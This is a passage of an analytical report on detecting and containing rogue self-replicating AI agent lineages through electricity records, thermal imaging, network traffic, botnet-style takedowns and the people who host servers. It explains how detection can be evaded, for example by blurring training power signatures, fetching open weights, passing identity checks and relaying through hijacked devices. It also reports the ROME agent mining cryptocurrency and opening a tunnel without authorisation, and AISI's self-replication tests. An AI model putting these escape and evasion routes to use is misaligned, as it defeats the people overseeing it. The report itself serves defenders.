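Cooling equipment is conspicuous at large sites but less so at smaller ones, according to calculations in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). About 10,000 H100s fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers or chillers normally found on much bigger buildings. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

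Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better, but a lineage with one server uses only a thousandth of 10 MW.

Exotic hiding places probably matter less than ordinary ones. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that heat would rarely give away a data centre on the seabed, except in very shallow or calm water. It also concludes that disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building would be easier.

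A handheld or drone-mounted thermal camera can find much smaller heat sources, including a single hot room. But bakeries, laundries and greenhouses are hot too, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining infrared images with inspections of suspect sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining images with power records because, they argue, the two signals are independent. This seems too hopeful for small sites. A refrigerated warehouse draws steady power and has big cooling units on its roof, so it would look suspicious in both the power records and the images.

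### Why a load doesn't identify its user

Even at 10 MW, many customers have similar loads. Koopmanschap and Barten mention 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, along with smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospitals. At 100 kW, millions of American customers could have a similar load.

Finer measurements can reveal when many chips are training a model together. The chips compute at full power, then draw less while they exchange results, and repeat this about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations, it recognised at least 96% of five-minute recordings of training, with a 1% false-alarm rate. This required at least two meter readings a second, 1,800 times as often as a smart meter that records every 15 minutes.

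An operator could blur the rhythm by varying the amount of work in each cycle. Even against the most effective version that Kimpson and colleagues tried, their detector caught 87% of training runs within a day. That version also needed 93% more computing to reach the same result, although they measured this increase only on a very small model. They haven't yet tested the detector at a real data centre.

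This would help against a lineage that trained its own models on a large cluster. But most lineages would run models that are already trained, and a server that answers many agents' requests keeps adding and dropping them, which blurs any steady rhythm in its power draw. Some innocent loads also have a steady rhythm and can trigger the detector. Even where power readings separate training from other work, they can't distinguish a rogue agent from a company's customer-service chatbot running on the same model.

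### How authorities find illegal cryptocurrency mines

Police and power companies already search for hidden computers on a large scale. Many cryptocurrency miners steal the electricity for their specialised machines, which run day and night doing calculations that earn coins.

Malaysia has one of the best-documented campaigns against bitcoin miners who steal electricity. The Star's *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1bil of electricity from Malaysian grid* (2025) describes drones that look for unexpected heat above shops and abandoned houses, and police with handheld sensors that detect irregular power use. Some residents complained about strange bird sounds, which were recordings that miners played to cover the noise of their machines.

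Malaysia has seized over 75,000 crypto mining machines and arrested 629 people since 2022 in raids on mines that stole power (The Star, *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022*, 2026). *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026) reports 3,049 raids by May 2026, or about 25 machines per raid. According to *Malaysia cracks down on illegal Bitcoin miners after $1B in stolen electricity* (Ngo, 2025), authorities found around 14,000 illegal sites in five years, and the national power company lost more than $1 billion, an average of over $70,000 per site. At an assumed 10 cents per kWh, $70,000 would power an eight-GPU server for almost eight years.

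The campaign hasn't ended the problem. Recorded cases rose from 610 in 2018 to 2,397 in 2024, according to Antena 3's *Cum fură minerii ilegali de Bitcoin curent*, though better detection may explain part of the rise. Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026) reports that inspectors suspected two houses of stealing about RM34,000 of power a month.

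Meters seem to have caught mostly smaller thefts. Free Malaysia Today's *5,133 kes curi elektrik sejak 2021, kerugian cecah RM41 juta* (2026) reports 5,133 cases since 2021, with losses of RM41 million, or about RM8,000 a case. The figures answered an MP's question about how many cases transformer meters and smart meters had detected. The same ministry estimates losses to miners alone at RM700 million a year, so either the meters missed most of the big mines or the authorities counted those separately.

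Raids in the state of Johor in July 2026 show why cryptocurrency miners steal electricity. The Straits Times' *3 arrested in Johor for stealing electricity to mine cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that police seized 71 mining machines from four premises. Antena 3 says that the machines had bypassed the meters for about a month and used about €14,500 of electricity to earn between €17,200 and €21,500. Paying for that electricity would have taken 67–84% of the income, whereas the 40 agents with a shared server would spend less than 4% of theirs on electricity.

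The Johor mine was also much bigger than most lineages' sites would be. Assuming electricity cost 10 cents per kWh, it drew about 230 kW, as much as 22 eight-GPU servers. Antena 3 calls it a relatively small case by Malaysian standards. Thai investigators dismantled three larger networks in 2025 and seized over 6,390 machines. One network used about €575,000 of electricity a month and paid for only a small part of it.

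Iran is a closer comparison, because mining cryptocurrency there without a licence is illegal even for people who pay their electricity bills. Household electricity is so heavily subsidised that a miner can profit without tampering with the meter. The state power company, Tavanir, has offered rewards for reporting unlicensed machines, and by 2024 it had announced finding more than 200,000. Informants may therefore be more useful than meters for detecting a lineage that pays for its electricity.

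Malaysian law would help defenders little in such a case. *Deputy Home Minister*, from the technology site Lowyat.NET, explains that cryptocurrency mining there is illegal only if the miner connects to the supply without authorisation, tampers with a meter, disrupts the supply or lacks a required licence. A lineage that pays for its power avoids the first three, and no country yet requires a licence to run an open-weight model at home.

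The electricity account may also lead to the wrong person. Yahya (2026) reports in *Pemilik rumah sewa jadi mangsa pelombongan Bitcoin berdepan tuntutan TNB* that Malaysian landlords whose tenants mined Bitcoin face claims of hundreds of thousands of ringgit from the power company. The deputy energy minister has advised landlords to put the account in the tenant's name, which would also give investigators a better lead.

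### Limits on searching homes and meter data

American courts have considered both heat readings and electricity records, mostly because indoor cannabis growers use a lot of power. In *Kyllo v. United States*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 2001, federal agents in a car pointed a thermal camera at Danny Kyllo's home and saw that the garage roof and a side wall were unusually hot. They used this, along with informants' tips and electricity bills, to get a search warrant, and found more than 100 cannabis plants.

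The court ruled that the scan was a search. If the government uses a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that it could otherwise get only by going inside, it normally needs a warrant. The judges rejected the argument that the camera had measured only heat leaving the walls. They noted that an industrial complex has less protection than a home, so police have more freedom to scan a warehouse than a house. The rule may also weaken as ordinary people buy thermal cameras for their phones.

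In the Naperville case, an Illinois city recorded each household's electricity use every 15 minutes and stored the data for up to three years. Residents couldn't opt out. The Seventh Circuit decided that this, too, was a search, because the readings can reveal when people sleep, eat and leave the house. But it found the search reasonable, since the city collected the data to run the grid and had promised not to give it to police without a warrant or court order.

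The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or made them easier for police to get. A programme to find AI in homes would probably need to do both. But Kerr (2018), in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes*, points out that the readings may stop counting as a search once smart meters are in general public use.

The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Chatrie v. United States* could strengthen electricity customers' privacy. The court held that police carry out a search when they obtain a phone's location history from a technology company. Mondaq's *Cell-phone Location And The Fourth Amendment* notes that the ruling formally covers only location data but that its reasoning could extend further. The court rejected the idea that people give up their privacy just by using a phone in ordinary ways, and the Seventh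 Circuit had said much the same in Naperville about having electricity at home.

The power company in Sacramento, California, tried the kind of mass screening that defenders might want. For about a decade, it searched the records of 650,000 customers for signs of cannabis growing and passed more than 33,000 tips to police, according to EFF, a digital-rights group whose lawyers challenged the practice. In January 2026, the Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* ordered the company to stop giving police data on whole zip codes without an ongoing investigation. The court relied on a state privacy statute and rejected the claim under California's constitution, so other states may not have the same protection.

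The company's threshold for suspicion fell from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. An eight-GPU server would raise the monthly use of a house that normally consumes 900 kWh to about 8,500, above both thresholds. The lower threshold would still miss a house with five gaming desktops, and it flagged many innocent people. EFF reports that one of the company's own analysts admitted to using 3,500 kWh in a month.

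### Generators, solar panels and batteries

A lineage can avoid the power company by generating its own electricity, but this is much easier for a desktop than for a server. If solar panels produce 20% of their maximum output on average, a machine needs panels rated at five times its power draw. A desktop needs 2.5 kW, or about seven panels, which is fewer than many houses have. An eight-GPU server needs 52 kW, or 130 panels covering about as much ground as a tennis court. To run for 16 hours without sun, the server also needs around 166 kWh of storage, a dozen times the capacity of a typical home battery. Cloudy winters would require more panels and more storage.

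A diesel generator takes up less space, but it is loud, and at 0.3 litres per kWh it would burn 75 litres a day to power the server. Somebody would have to deliver that fuel.

On-site generation is becoming normal for the largest data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to become less suspicious because of policies that encourage data centres to supply their own power. Covertly generating enough power for 100,000 chips would take a government's resources, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares the power required with the output of an aircraft carrier's reactors.

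Batteries charged from the grid can disguise a load's pattern over time, but they don't reduce the monthly total. They also keep machines running after a disconnection. A 13.5 kWh home battery would power the server for 78 minutes or the desktop for 27 hours. A copy that noticed the loss of grid power could use that time to start a replacement elsewhere.

### Disconnecting a building

The power company can often disconnect a customer within minutes, because many smart meters contain a switch that it can operate remotely. A landlord or building manager can also turn off the supply by hand. The company has reason to disconnect a customer who steals power or has illegal wiring, which can start fires. If the customer pays on time and has safe wiring, defenders would need some other legal ground.

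Like draining a lineage's money, cutting the power may only suspend the agents, so someone also has to take the machine away.

Mistakes are likely to do serious harm because the customers whose electricity use looks most like a server's often most need uninterrupted power. Hospitals, refrigerated warehouses and telephone exchanges all have high, steady loads. Some households use a lot of electricity because of illness. Alfonso Nguyen, one of the Sacramento customers, uses more than average because of a spinal injury. Sheriff's deputies came to his home on a mistaken tip, accused him of growing cannabis and threatened to arrest him when he refused a search. Nguyen (2025) writes in *Declaration of Alfonso Nguyen* that this made him fear for his physical safety.

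Suppose investigators are 90% sure that a warehouse contains a lineage's servers. If they are wrong and the warehouse stores $500,000 of frozen food that would spoil, disconnecting it has an expected cost of $50,000. In general, if p is the chance that they are right, H the harm from a mistake, V the cost of a visit and D the damage the lineage would do while they arranged one, they should inspect first when

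(1 − p)H > V + D

If a visit costs $5,000, this favours inspection unless the delay would allow more than $45,000 of damage. Investigators who were 99% sure would not have this reason to wait. For a home with a patient on a ventilator, H is far too large to justify cutting the power without checking. A regional blackout would extend these harms to everyone in the area.

Screening every large user would take much more work in total. Sacramento's programme produced about one tip a year for every 200 customers. The same rate across roughly 140 million American homes would produce 700,000 tips a year. If two officers spent an hour on each, the visits would take 1.4 million officer-hours a year. Even if 1,000 of those homes contained a lineage's server, about 699 of every 700 visits would be to innocent people. These numbers would probably get worse as more households bought heat pumps and electric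 cars.

Electricity records are far more useful once investigators have addresses to check. If payments or a seller's records pointed to 20 buildings, a judge could approve access to a month of hourly readings for those 20, and the power company would not need to share anyone else's records. A steady 10 kW load that began the week after a server was delivered would be good evidence for a search warrant.

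## Bandwidth: traffic, internet providers and hijacked machines

Internet providers can see how much data each customer sends and receives, and when, even if they can't read it. How much this reveals about a lineage depends on what its agents are doing, because running a model produces very little traffic and copying one produces a great deal.

### How much traffic each task produces

A token of English text averages about four characters, or 32 bits, so a model writing 100 tokens a second produces about 3.2 kilobits a second. Packet headers and encryption can multiply this many times, but the total would still be far less than a video call uses.

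An agent creates more traffic if its model runs elsewhere, because it has to send its notes and instructions again with every step. Reading web pages adds more. (The prompt length, page size and ten-second intervals in the table are assumptions.)

| Task | Data | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 100 tokens a second | 35 MB a day | 3 kilobits a second |
| Sending a 100,000-token prompt every ten seconds | 3.5 GB a day | 320 kilobits a second |
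| Loading a 2.5 MB web page every ten seconds | 22 GB a day | 2 megabits a second |
| Copying 500 GB of weights | 500 GB, once | Whatever the line allows |

Streaming a film in high definition takes about 5 megabits a second, so none of the first three tasks would stand out in an ordinary home. Forty agents sharing a server and each reading the web at 2 megabits a second would download over 860 GB a day, which would be unusual for a house but not for an office.

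The weights of a trillion-parameter model, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, take up about 500 GB. Sending S gigabytes over a line that carries B gigabits a second takes

t = 8S/B

seconds. For 500 GB, this comes to about 2.3 days at 20 megabits a second and 67 minutes at one gigabit. A single copy moves as much data as the model would write in 40 years at 100 tokens a second.

### Why copying is easier to notice, and why the signal is weak

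Most households download much more than they upload, so a home computer that uploads 500 GB in two days is unusual. In a data centre, an upload of that size could easily be a backup.

Slow lines also limit how fast a lineage can spread. At 20 megabits a second, each copy can send its weights to at most 0.43 new machines a day, which is still about four times the spawn rate of 0.10 in the earlier example. To lower the limit to 0.10, a provider would have to cap uploads at 4.6 megabits a second, which would inconvenience customers who back up photos or work from home.

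Air, Volkov and colleagues showed in experiments that models can copy themselves across vulnerable machines (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). One of these models had about 119 GB of weights, which take about 16 minutes to send at one gigabit a second. Air and colleagues note that defenders can look for large transfers, but that companies working with AI make them routinely.

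With an open-weight model, the old machine may not have to send the weights. The new machine can download them from a public site, and the old one sends only the agent's instructions, memory and keys, which may fit in a few megabytes. An internet provider can't distinguish the download of the weights from any other user's. The site can record who requested them, but if 100 of a model's 100,000 monthly downloads go to a lineage (both numbers are assumptions), 999 of every 1,000 recorded downloads will be unrelated to it.

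The signal is much better for a closed model, because nobody has a good reason to move its weights out of the developer's network. The developer can also limit how much data leaves the servers that hold the weights. A server that writes 100 tokens a second for each of 1,000 customers sends about 35 GB of text a day. A cap at twice that level wouldn't affect the customers, and a thief would need at least a week to copy out 500 GB of weights.

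### What each network company can see and block

Data crosses the internet in packets. Each packet carries the IP addresses of its sender and recipient, which are numbers that identify machines on the network. Encryption hides a packet's contents but not its destination address.

| Company | What it can usually see | What it can't see | What it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet provider | Who the customer is, which addresses they contact, and the size and time of each transfer | Encrypted prompts, replies and files | One customer's line, or all its customers' access to an address |
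| Hosting network | The same for each server, plus the account that pays for it | The contents of encrypted traffic | The server |
| Domain registry or registrar | The name and contact details someone gave, and where the web address points | Any of the traffic | The web address |

Customers can hide more with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through another company's server. Their internet provider then sees only that server's address, and anyone who wants to know the real destination has to ask the VPN company.

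Providers also carry too much traffic to examine all of it closely. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) explains that censors may not be able to check every connection, so they often run a quick, rough check on many and closely examine only the more interesting ones. The rough checks block some innocent sites and miss some of the intended ones, and a provider looking for a lineage would make similar errors.

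The hosting network can usually act most effectively, because it can trace traffic to one paying customer and switch off that customer's server without affecting the others. A domain registry can do much less, because suspending a web address hurts a business that relies on its own site, but an agent that finds clients on a freelance platform may not have a website.

### How a firewall caught ROME

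ROME is an experimental AI agent from a lab linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduced it, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the lab's training servers. The violations included attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The researchers first suspected a wrong setting or an outside hacker. But the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals, so they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training logs and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent, ROME, was running code. ROME was using GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened an encrypted tunnel to an outside machine, which could have let someone on that machine get back in through the firewall.

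Nobody had asked ROME to do either of these things, and its tasks didn't require them. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes the mining as a side effect of reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding good results. It also reports that the team then tightened the restrictions on ROME.

The firewall flagged the right servers but didn't show what was causing the traffic. The researchers could trace it to ROME only because they had logs of everything their agent did, and a company that rents a server to a stranger has no such logs. Mining also tends to involve distinctive traffic. An agent that writes code for clients contacts much the same sites as a human programmer, so a rule that catches miners would miss it.

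A stricter firewall could allow connections only to a list of approved addresses. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) finds that such a list could have exposed ROME's tunnel if the agent had opened it with a tool that records the destination. The list would have missed some OpenAI agents that passed messages to one another through a software repository, because they already had permission to use it. An approved list makes sense for a company that runs its own agents, but a host could hardly impose one on customers who rent servers to run their own businesses.

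### Leaving the bills to somebody else

An agent that breaks into other people's computers uses hardware and power that the owners pay for. The eight-GPU server in the earlier examples contains $240,000 of chips and uses $297 of electricity a week. Freezing the agent's stablecoins or checking the identities of people who rent servers wouldn't stop it.

But good targets are scarce. Air and colleagues say that few servers exposed to the internet have suitable GPUs, and they think the main bottleneck is probably finding such servers that an agent can also break into. There are far more gaming computers, but their owners may notice that games run slowly and the fans never stop. Running a gaming desktop around the clock would add as much as $62 a month to an American owner's electricity bill.

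Hijacked webcams and TV boxes can't run a capable model, but they can relay traffic so that it appears to come from an ordinary home. In July 2026 the FBI seized hundreds of domains associated with NetNut, a service that sold access to home internet connections. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that security firms had linked NetNut to at least two million devices infected with malware.

Hijacking gives defenders a big advantage because the owner of a hijacked server can call the police and let them examine the machine. But the owner has to notice the intrusion first, and Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which the median company took 10 days to do so. That is long enough to send 119 GB of weights about 900 times at one gigabit a second, and a lineage would run out of suitable machines well before it had sent that many copies.

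### What happened after botnet takedowns

A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that a remote operator controls. In 2026, police and security companies disrupted several large ones, with mixed results.

On March 19, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets. The four had infected more than three million devices, mostly things like video recorders, webcams and routers, and their operators rented out the botnets to flood websites with traffic. Investigators seized web domains and virtual servers, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets* (2026). Some of the servers that controlled Kimwolf's hijacked devices were ordinary rentals from the cloud company DigitalOcean, according to an affidavit described in Pulsedive's *The Operations of the Swarm*.

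Network companies had already been blocking these botnets for months. FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* (2026) reports that the network operator Lumen "null-routed" more than 550 command servers in four months, meaning that its routers discarded all traffic to them. The headline was premature, since the botnets were still large enough in March to need an international police operation.

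The seizures worked better, at least against Aisuru. The security company Bitsight was recording Aisuru's commands at the time, and its *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* shows them falling from 686 to zero overnight. The botnet returned after three weeks at about a third of its former strength, with 521 attack commands a day, down from 1,559. Its operators tried 123 new command servers in one week in late March, then used about one at a time. The registrar and the registry also suspended the web address that the botnet's devices used to find the command servers, although it was paid up until June.

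Kimwolf came back in a form harder to cut off. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reports that the botnet's new version finds its command server through a directory on the Ethereum blockchain, where no registrar can suspend an entry. This version was already active in February, a month before the seizures. Unit 42, the security research group that analysed it, says its developers were responding to server takedowns in December 2025.

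A public directory also helps defenders, who can read each new address as soon as the bots can. Bitsight found five servers listed in the entry for a related program. But someone still has to switch the servers off, and the ones Unit 42 traced for Kimwolf were in Russia.

The Sality botnet, which had been running since 2003, had no central server to seize because its infected machines passed instructions to one another. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) reports that it had up to a million machines at its peak and that Europol, the EU's police agency, had been working to dismantle it since 2017. By August 2026, about 15,000 machines were left.

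Every Sality machine kept a list of other members and checked every 40 minutes whether they still answered. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes how, on August 31, the security company and its partners joined the network with their own machines and replaced the real members on the lists with them. Sality couldn't keep these machines out because it accepted any machine that answered correctly. Authorities also took action against web domains linked to Sality, and internet providers are helping to find and notify the victims, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

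CrowdStrike expects the isolation to be permanent, because the operator can't update the software on the infected machines. Three months is too short to confirm that. Any other malware that Sality had installed keeps running until the owners remove it.

Other criminal networks have needed repeated action. American authorities disrupted Moobot with a court's approval in 2024, but it was still active two years later, when Lake examined one of its servers (*Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity*, 2026). *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that police took 102 servers from StealC, a password-stealing program, in November 2026, five months after they first moved against it.

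Timing can matter a lot when a network has several ways to communicate. Glassworm, which targeted software developers, had four. TechRadar's *Adversaries are no longer just targeting products* (2026) lists a blockchain, the BitTorrent file-sharing network and Google Calendar among them. Blocking any of these outright would have affected a huge number of ordinary users. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) describes how the company, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation, a security nonprofit, instead disrupted Glassworm's use of all four at once. If they had closed the channels one at a time, the operators could have used the remaining ones to send out repairs.

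Unlike a hijacked webcam, which does nothing for its operator without orders, a copy of a lineage that runs its own model can keep working, earning money and spreading after it is cut off from the other copies. The methods used against botnets would probably work best on the simple devices that relay a lineage's traffic.

Even a takedown as effective as the one against Aisuru might not last. If defenders disabled two-thirds of a lineage's copies, and the rest multiplied at the 4% a day from the earlier example, the lineage would recover in (ln 3)/0.04, or about 27 days. Defenders would have to repeat the operation about every four weeks to keep the population from growing.

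### Blocking an address that many people share

If a host refuses to switch off a server, internet providers elsewhere can refuse to carry traffic to the server's address. Spanish providers have done this against pirated football streams since February 2025, blocking lists of IP addresses during matches with a court's authorisation.

OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* measured the effects from January to June 2026. During most matches, blocking 4 to 20 addresses within an hour affected more than 400,000 web domains, because large hosting companies put many customers' sites behind the same address. One address at the website builder Squarespace accounted for 18,592 domains. The affected sites included the Australian Senate's and several of Amnesty International's. Some sites had other addresses that may have kept working.

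Most Spanish providers lift their blocks soon after the match. In Italy, a similar system called Piracy Shield leaves them in place almost indefinitely. APNIC's *An Italian case study* (2025) explains that hosting companies reassign old addresses, so a block meant for a pirate can later hit an innocent new customer. Prado, who helped check the blocked sites, reports that more than 500 had nothing to do with streaming. The blocks can also disrupt email. A lineage can leave an address within minutes, so a block on one of its servers should expire after a few days unless there is a reason to renew it.

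Websites can cause similar harm when they block visitors from a suspicious address. There aren't enough addresses of the older type, IPv4, for everyone, so many providers put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, find that this is especially common in Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia. Customers of the network company Cloudflare limited traffic from these shared addresses three times as often as from others, even though bots made a smaller share of the requests from shared addresses on average (7% compared with 13%). The internet provider is better placed to act because, if it keeps the right records, it can work out which customer was using the address at the time.

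### Privacy networks and peer-to-peer traffic

Privacy networks hide who is talking to whom by passing traffic through several machines. Blocking such a network can seem to do little damage if the only damage counted is lost websites. *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System* (2026) examines a service in which volunteers relay traffic for people in censored countries. More than 80% of the relays were on the networks of internet providers, which host few websites. A censor who blocked 5% of the networks with relays could stop more than half of the relays without losing any of the 100 most popular sites. The damage rose steeply once the blocklist included big cloud companies such as Amazon.

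These figures leave out the people who depend on Snowflake. A journalist who uses it to get past a government firewall may have no alternative, while a lineage could switch to a commercial VPN. Blocking the whole network to inconvenience a few agents would be hard to justify.

A lineage could also harm a privacy network by starting to use it. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported in February that the Kimwolf botnet disrupted I2P, an anonymous communications network, for about a week when the botnet's operators began using I2P to protect their command servers. The people who run such a network might therefore be willing to help defenders, even if they would never help a censor.

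Peer-to-peer networks, whose users fetch files directly from one another, could keep distributing open weights after public sites had removed them. *Network-level Censorship Attacks in the InterPlanetary File System* (2025) estimates that an attacker interfering with internet traffic could make only 0.5–8% of the content on one such network, IPFS, unavailable to everyone. However, the attacker could block more than three-quarters of the content for over 57% of the people requesting it.

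Blocking downloads of a dangerous model's weights might slow its spread, but a lineage needs only one successful download, because later copies can get the weights from the first. One way to block downloads is to divert traffic for whole ranges of addresses, including those of unrelated businesses. Blocking all peer-to-peer traffic would be less drastic than a national shutdown, but it would interfere with some video calls and game updates. An agent could also still fetch its weights from an ordinary web server.

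## People who lend their names, accounts and hands

An agent can order a server online, but somebody has to sign for it, carry it inside and plug it in. A lineage that owns its machines therefore needs people, who can refuse, make mistakes or go to the police.

### The jobs that still need a person

| Job | What the person supplies | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a bank account | A legal identity | Once, and again after each closure |
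| Opening electricity and internet accounts | A legal identity and a way to pay | Once per site |
| Signing a lease | A legal identity, often with proof of income | Once per site |
| Receiving and installing machines | An address and physical work | Once per machine |
| Repairs | Physical work and some skill | Whenever a part fails |
| Cashing out | An account in a real name | Whenever ordinary bills are due |

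An agent that rents servers with cryptocurrency can leave all of these jobs to its host, but an agent with its own machine needs at least one helper.

One helper may be enough for a small site. Someone with a spare room already has an address, an electricity account and an internet connection, so the site needs no new contracts. But the helper has to stay available to replace chips when they fail.

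The risk of exposure rises with the number of sites. Suppose each site has one helper, and each helper has a 10% chance per year of getting caught or informing the police. The chance that neither happens at any site during the year is 90% with one site, 35% with ten and 0.5% with 50. If each helper knows about only one site, the lineage may lose only the exposed site, unless a shared wallet or supplier leads investigators to the others.

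### Why people help

Some helpers know the work is dubious and do it for the money. Others think they are working for an ordinary customer. Sympathisers want the lineage to survive, perhaps because they believe AIs deserve freedom or have become attached to one. Owners set up an agent or supply its hardware, and take a share of its income.

| Helper | What might stop them | What probably won't |
|---|---|---|
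| Paid helper | A real risk of prosecution, or a reward for informing | A general awareness campaign |
| Deceived helper | A specific warning that arrives in time | Longer prison sentences |
| Sympathiser | Evidence that the lineage is hurting people | A reward |
| Owner who profits | Liability for damage, and seizure of the income | A warning about job scams |

People can move between these groups. Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lived experiences of money muling* that some people who move criminals' money through their own accounts become more aware of what they are doing over time. A deceived helper who works out the truth may quit or ask for more money.

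### How identity checks work

US banks must collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify the customer's identity. Online customers often photograph an identity document and take a selfie. Software checks the document for signs of forgery and compares its photo with the selfie. The customer may also have to turn their head to show that a live person is there. Banks also check sanctions lists and monitor accounts for unusual payments.

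Cloud companies usually ask for much less. Many accept an email address, a phone number and a payment card, relying on the card's issuer to have identified the customer. Freelance platforms often check workers' documents before paying them, but tend to know less about the customers who post jobs. An agent may therefore find it easier to hire people on these platforms than to work there.

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could get past an identity check. AISI's *RepliBench* describes 20 groups of tasks that an AI might need to do to copy itself across the internet. In one, a model had to produce a selfie and a matching photo of a made-up identity card that would fool a simple checking system. All seven models failed completely, and many drew crude cards using basic graphics code.

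The models did far better on other tasks. On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That is a fairly low threshold, because a 7% chance of success per attempt is enough to meet it if the attempts are independent. AISI concluded that models would have trouble using the traditional financial system without human help. It also expected scores on the identity check to rise substantially, because image generators had improved since the test.

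Later results support that expectation only indirectly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of the 20 groups of tasks. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were best at getting computing power and money, but the report doesn't give a separate score for the identity check.

Criminals provide more direct evidence. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026) lists documented cases of AI-generated documents getting past automated identity checks, and mentions a seller who pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 of them. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) describes how criminals can use synthetic faces to open money-laundering accounts, which removes the need for a human account holder. A frontier model of late 2026 might pass the simple AISI test that earlier models failed.

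Even a good check can fail if attempts are easy to repeat. If a check catches 95% of forgeries, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts will succeed. Banks can lower that chance by sharing details of the faces and documents they reject.

Identity checks that read the chip in a modern passport are much harder to fool with an image. The issuing government cryptographically signs the data on the chip, and an image generator can't forge that signature. If a bank reads the chip, a lineage has to use a real person's passport.

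People already buy and sell real identities. Oleksandr Didenko sold stolen American identities to North Korean workers, who used them to get jobs at 40 US companies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* reports that he received 60 months in prison and agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million. The FBI recommends that Americans consider locking their identity in E-Verify, the government's system for checking whether someone is allowed to work in the US. This helps protect people from identity theft, but it doesn't stop someone from renting out their own identity.

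### Companies without a human member

A company can sign a lease, own servers and hold a bank account, so it could give a lineage a legal identity. Some legal scholars argue that parts of the United States accidentally allow a company with no human members. A person would set up a limited liability company (LLC) with an agreement that ties its decisions to a program, then leave the company. Many states dissolve an LLC by default after about 90 days without members, and lawyers disagree about whether an agreement could override this for a program's benefit. The idea is largely untested in court. In Britain, every company needs at least one human director.

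Beneficial-ownership rules require a company to name the people who ultimately own or control it. The US Congress passed a law in 2021 to create a federal register of these people, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. American banks still generally ask a corporate customer to name anyone who owns at least 25% of it and one person with significant control over it. In the EU, a company that can't identify an owner must name its senior managers.

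A company with no members would still struggle to open a bank account without naming a human. Someone could agree to be named, but investigators could then question that person.

### What happened to the hosts of North Korean laptops

North Korea sends IT workers to get remote jobs at Western companies under false identities. The employer mails a laptop to an American address, where a paid host connects it to the internet and installs software that lets the worker use it from abroad. A home with many such laptops is called a laptop farm. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) cites an estimate that these schemes earn North Korea $800 million a year.

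Running a laptop farm is a lot like hosting a lineage's server, because in both cases the host provides a room, electricity and an internet connection for a customer who never visits. American prosecutions of people who ran laptop farms show how much they earn and what they risk.

| Helpers | Their pay | Money paid to the workers or earned for North Korea | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Knoot | $15,100 | Over $250,000 | 18 months |
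| Erick Prince | $89,000 | Over $943,000 | 18 months |
| Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang and four others | Nearly $700,000 in total | Over $5 million | 108 and 92 months for the Wangs |

The figures for Knoot and Prince come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*, which counts their sentences as the seventh and eighth of this kind in five months. Christina Chapman of Arizona charged $176,850 for similar services, according to Fortune (2025).

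A lineage that can afford its own server can probably also afford to pay a host. Knoot earned roughly $270 a week for hosting laptops over about 13 months, slightly less than the $297 of electricity that an eight-GPU server uses in a week. If 40 agents shared the server, each would pay him under $7 a week.

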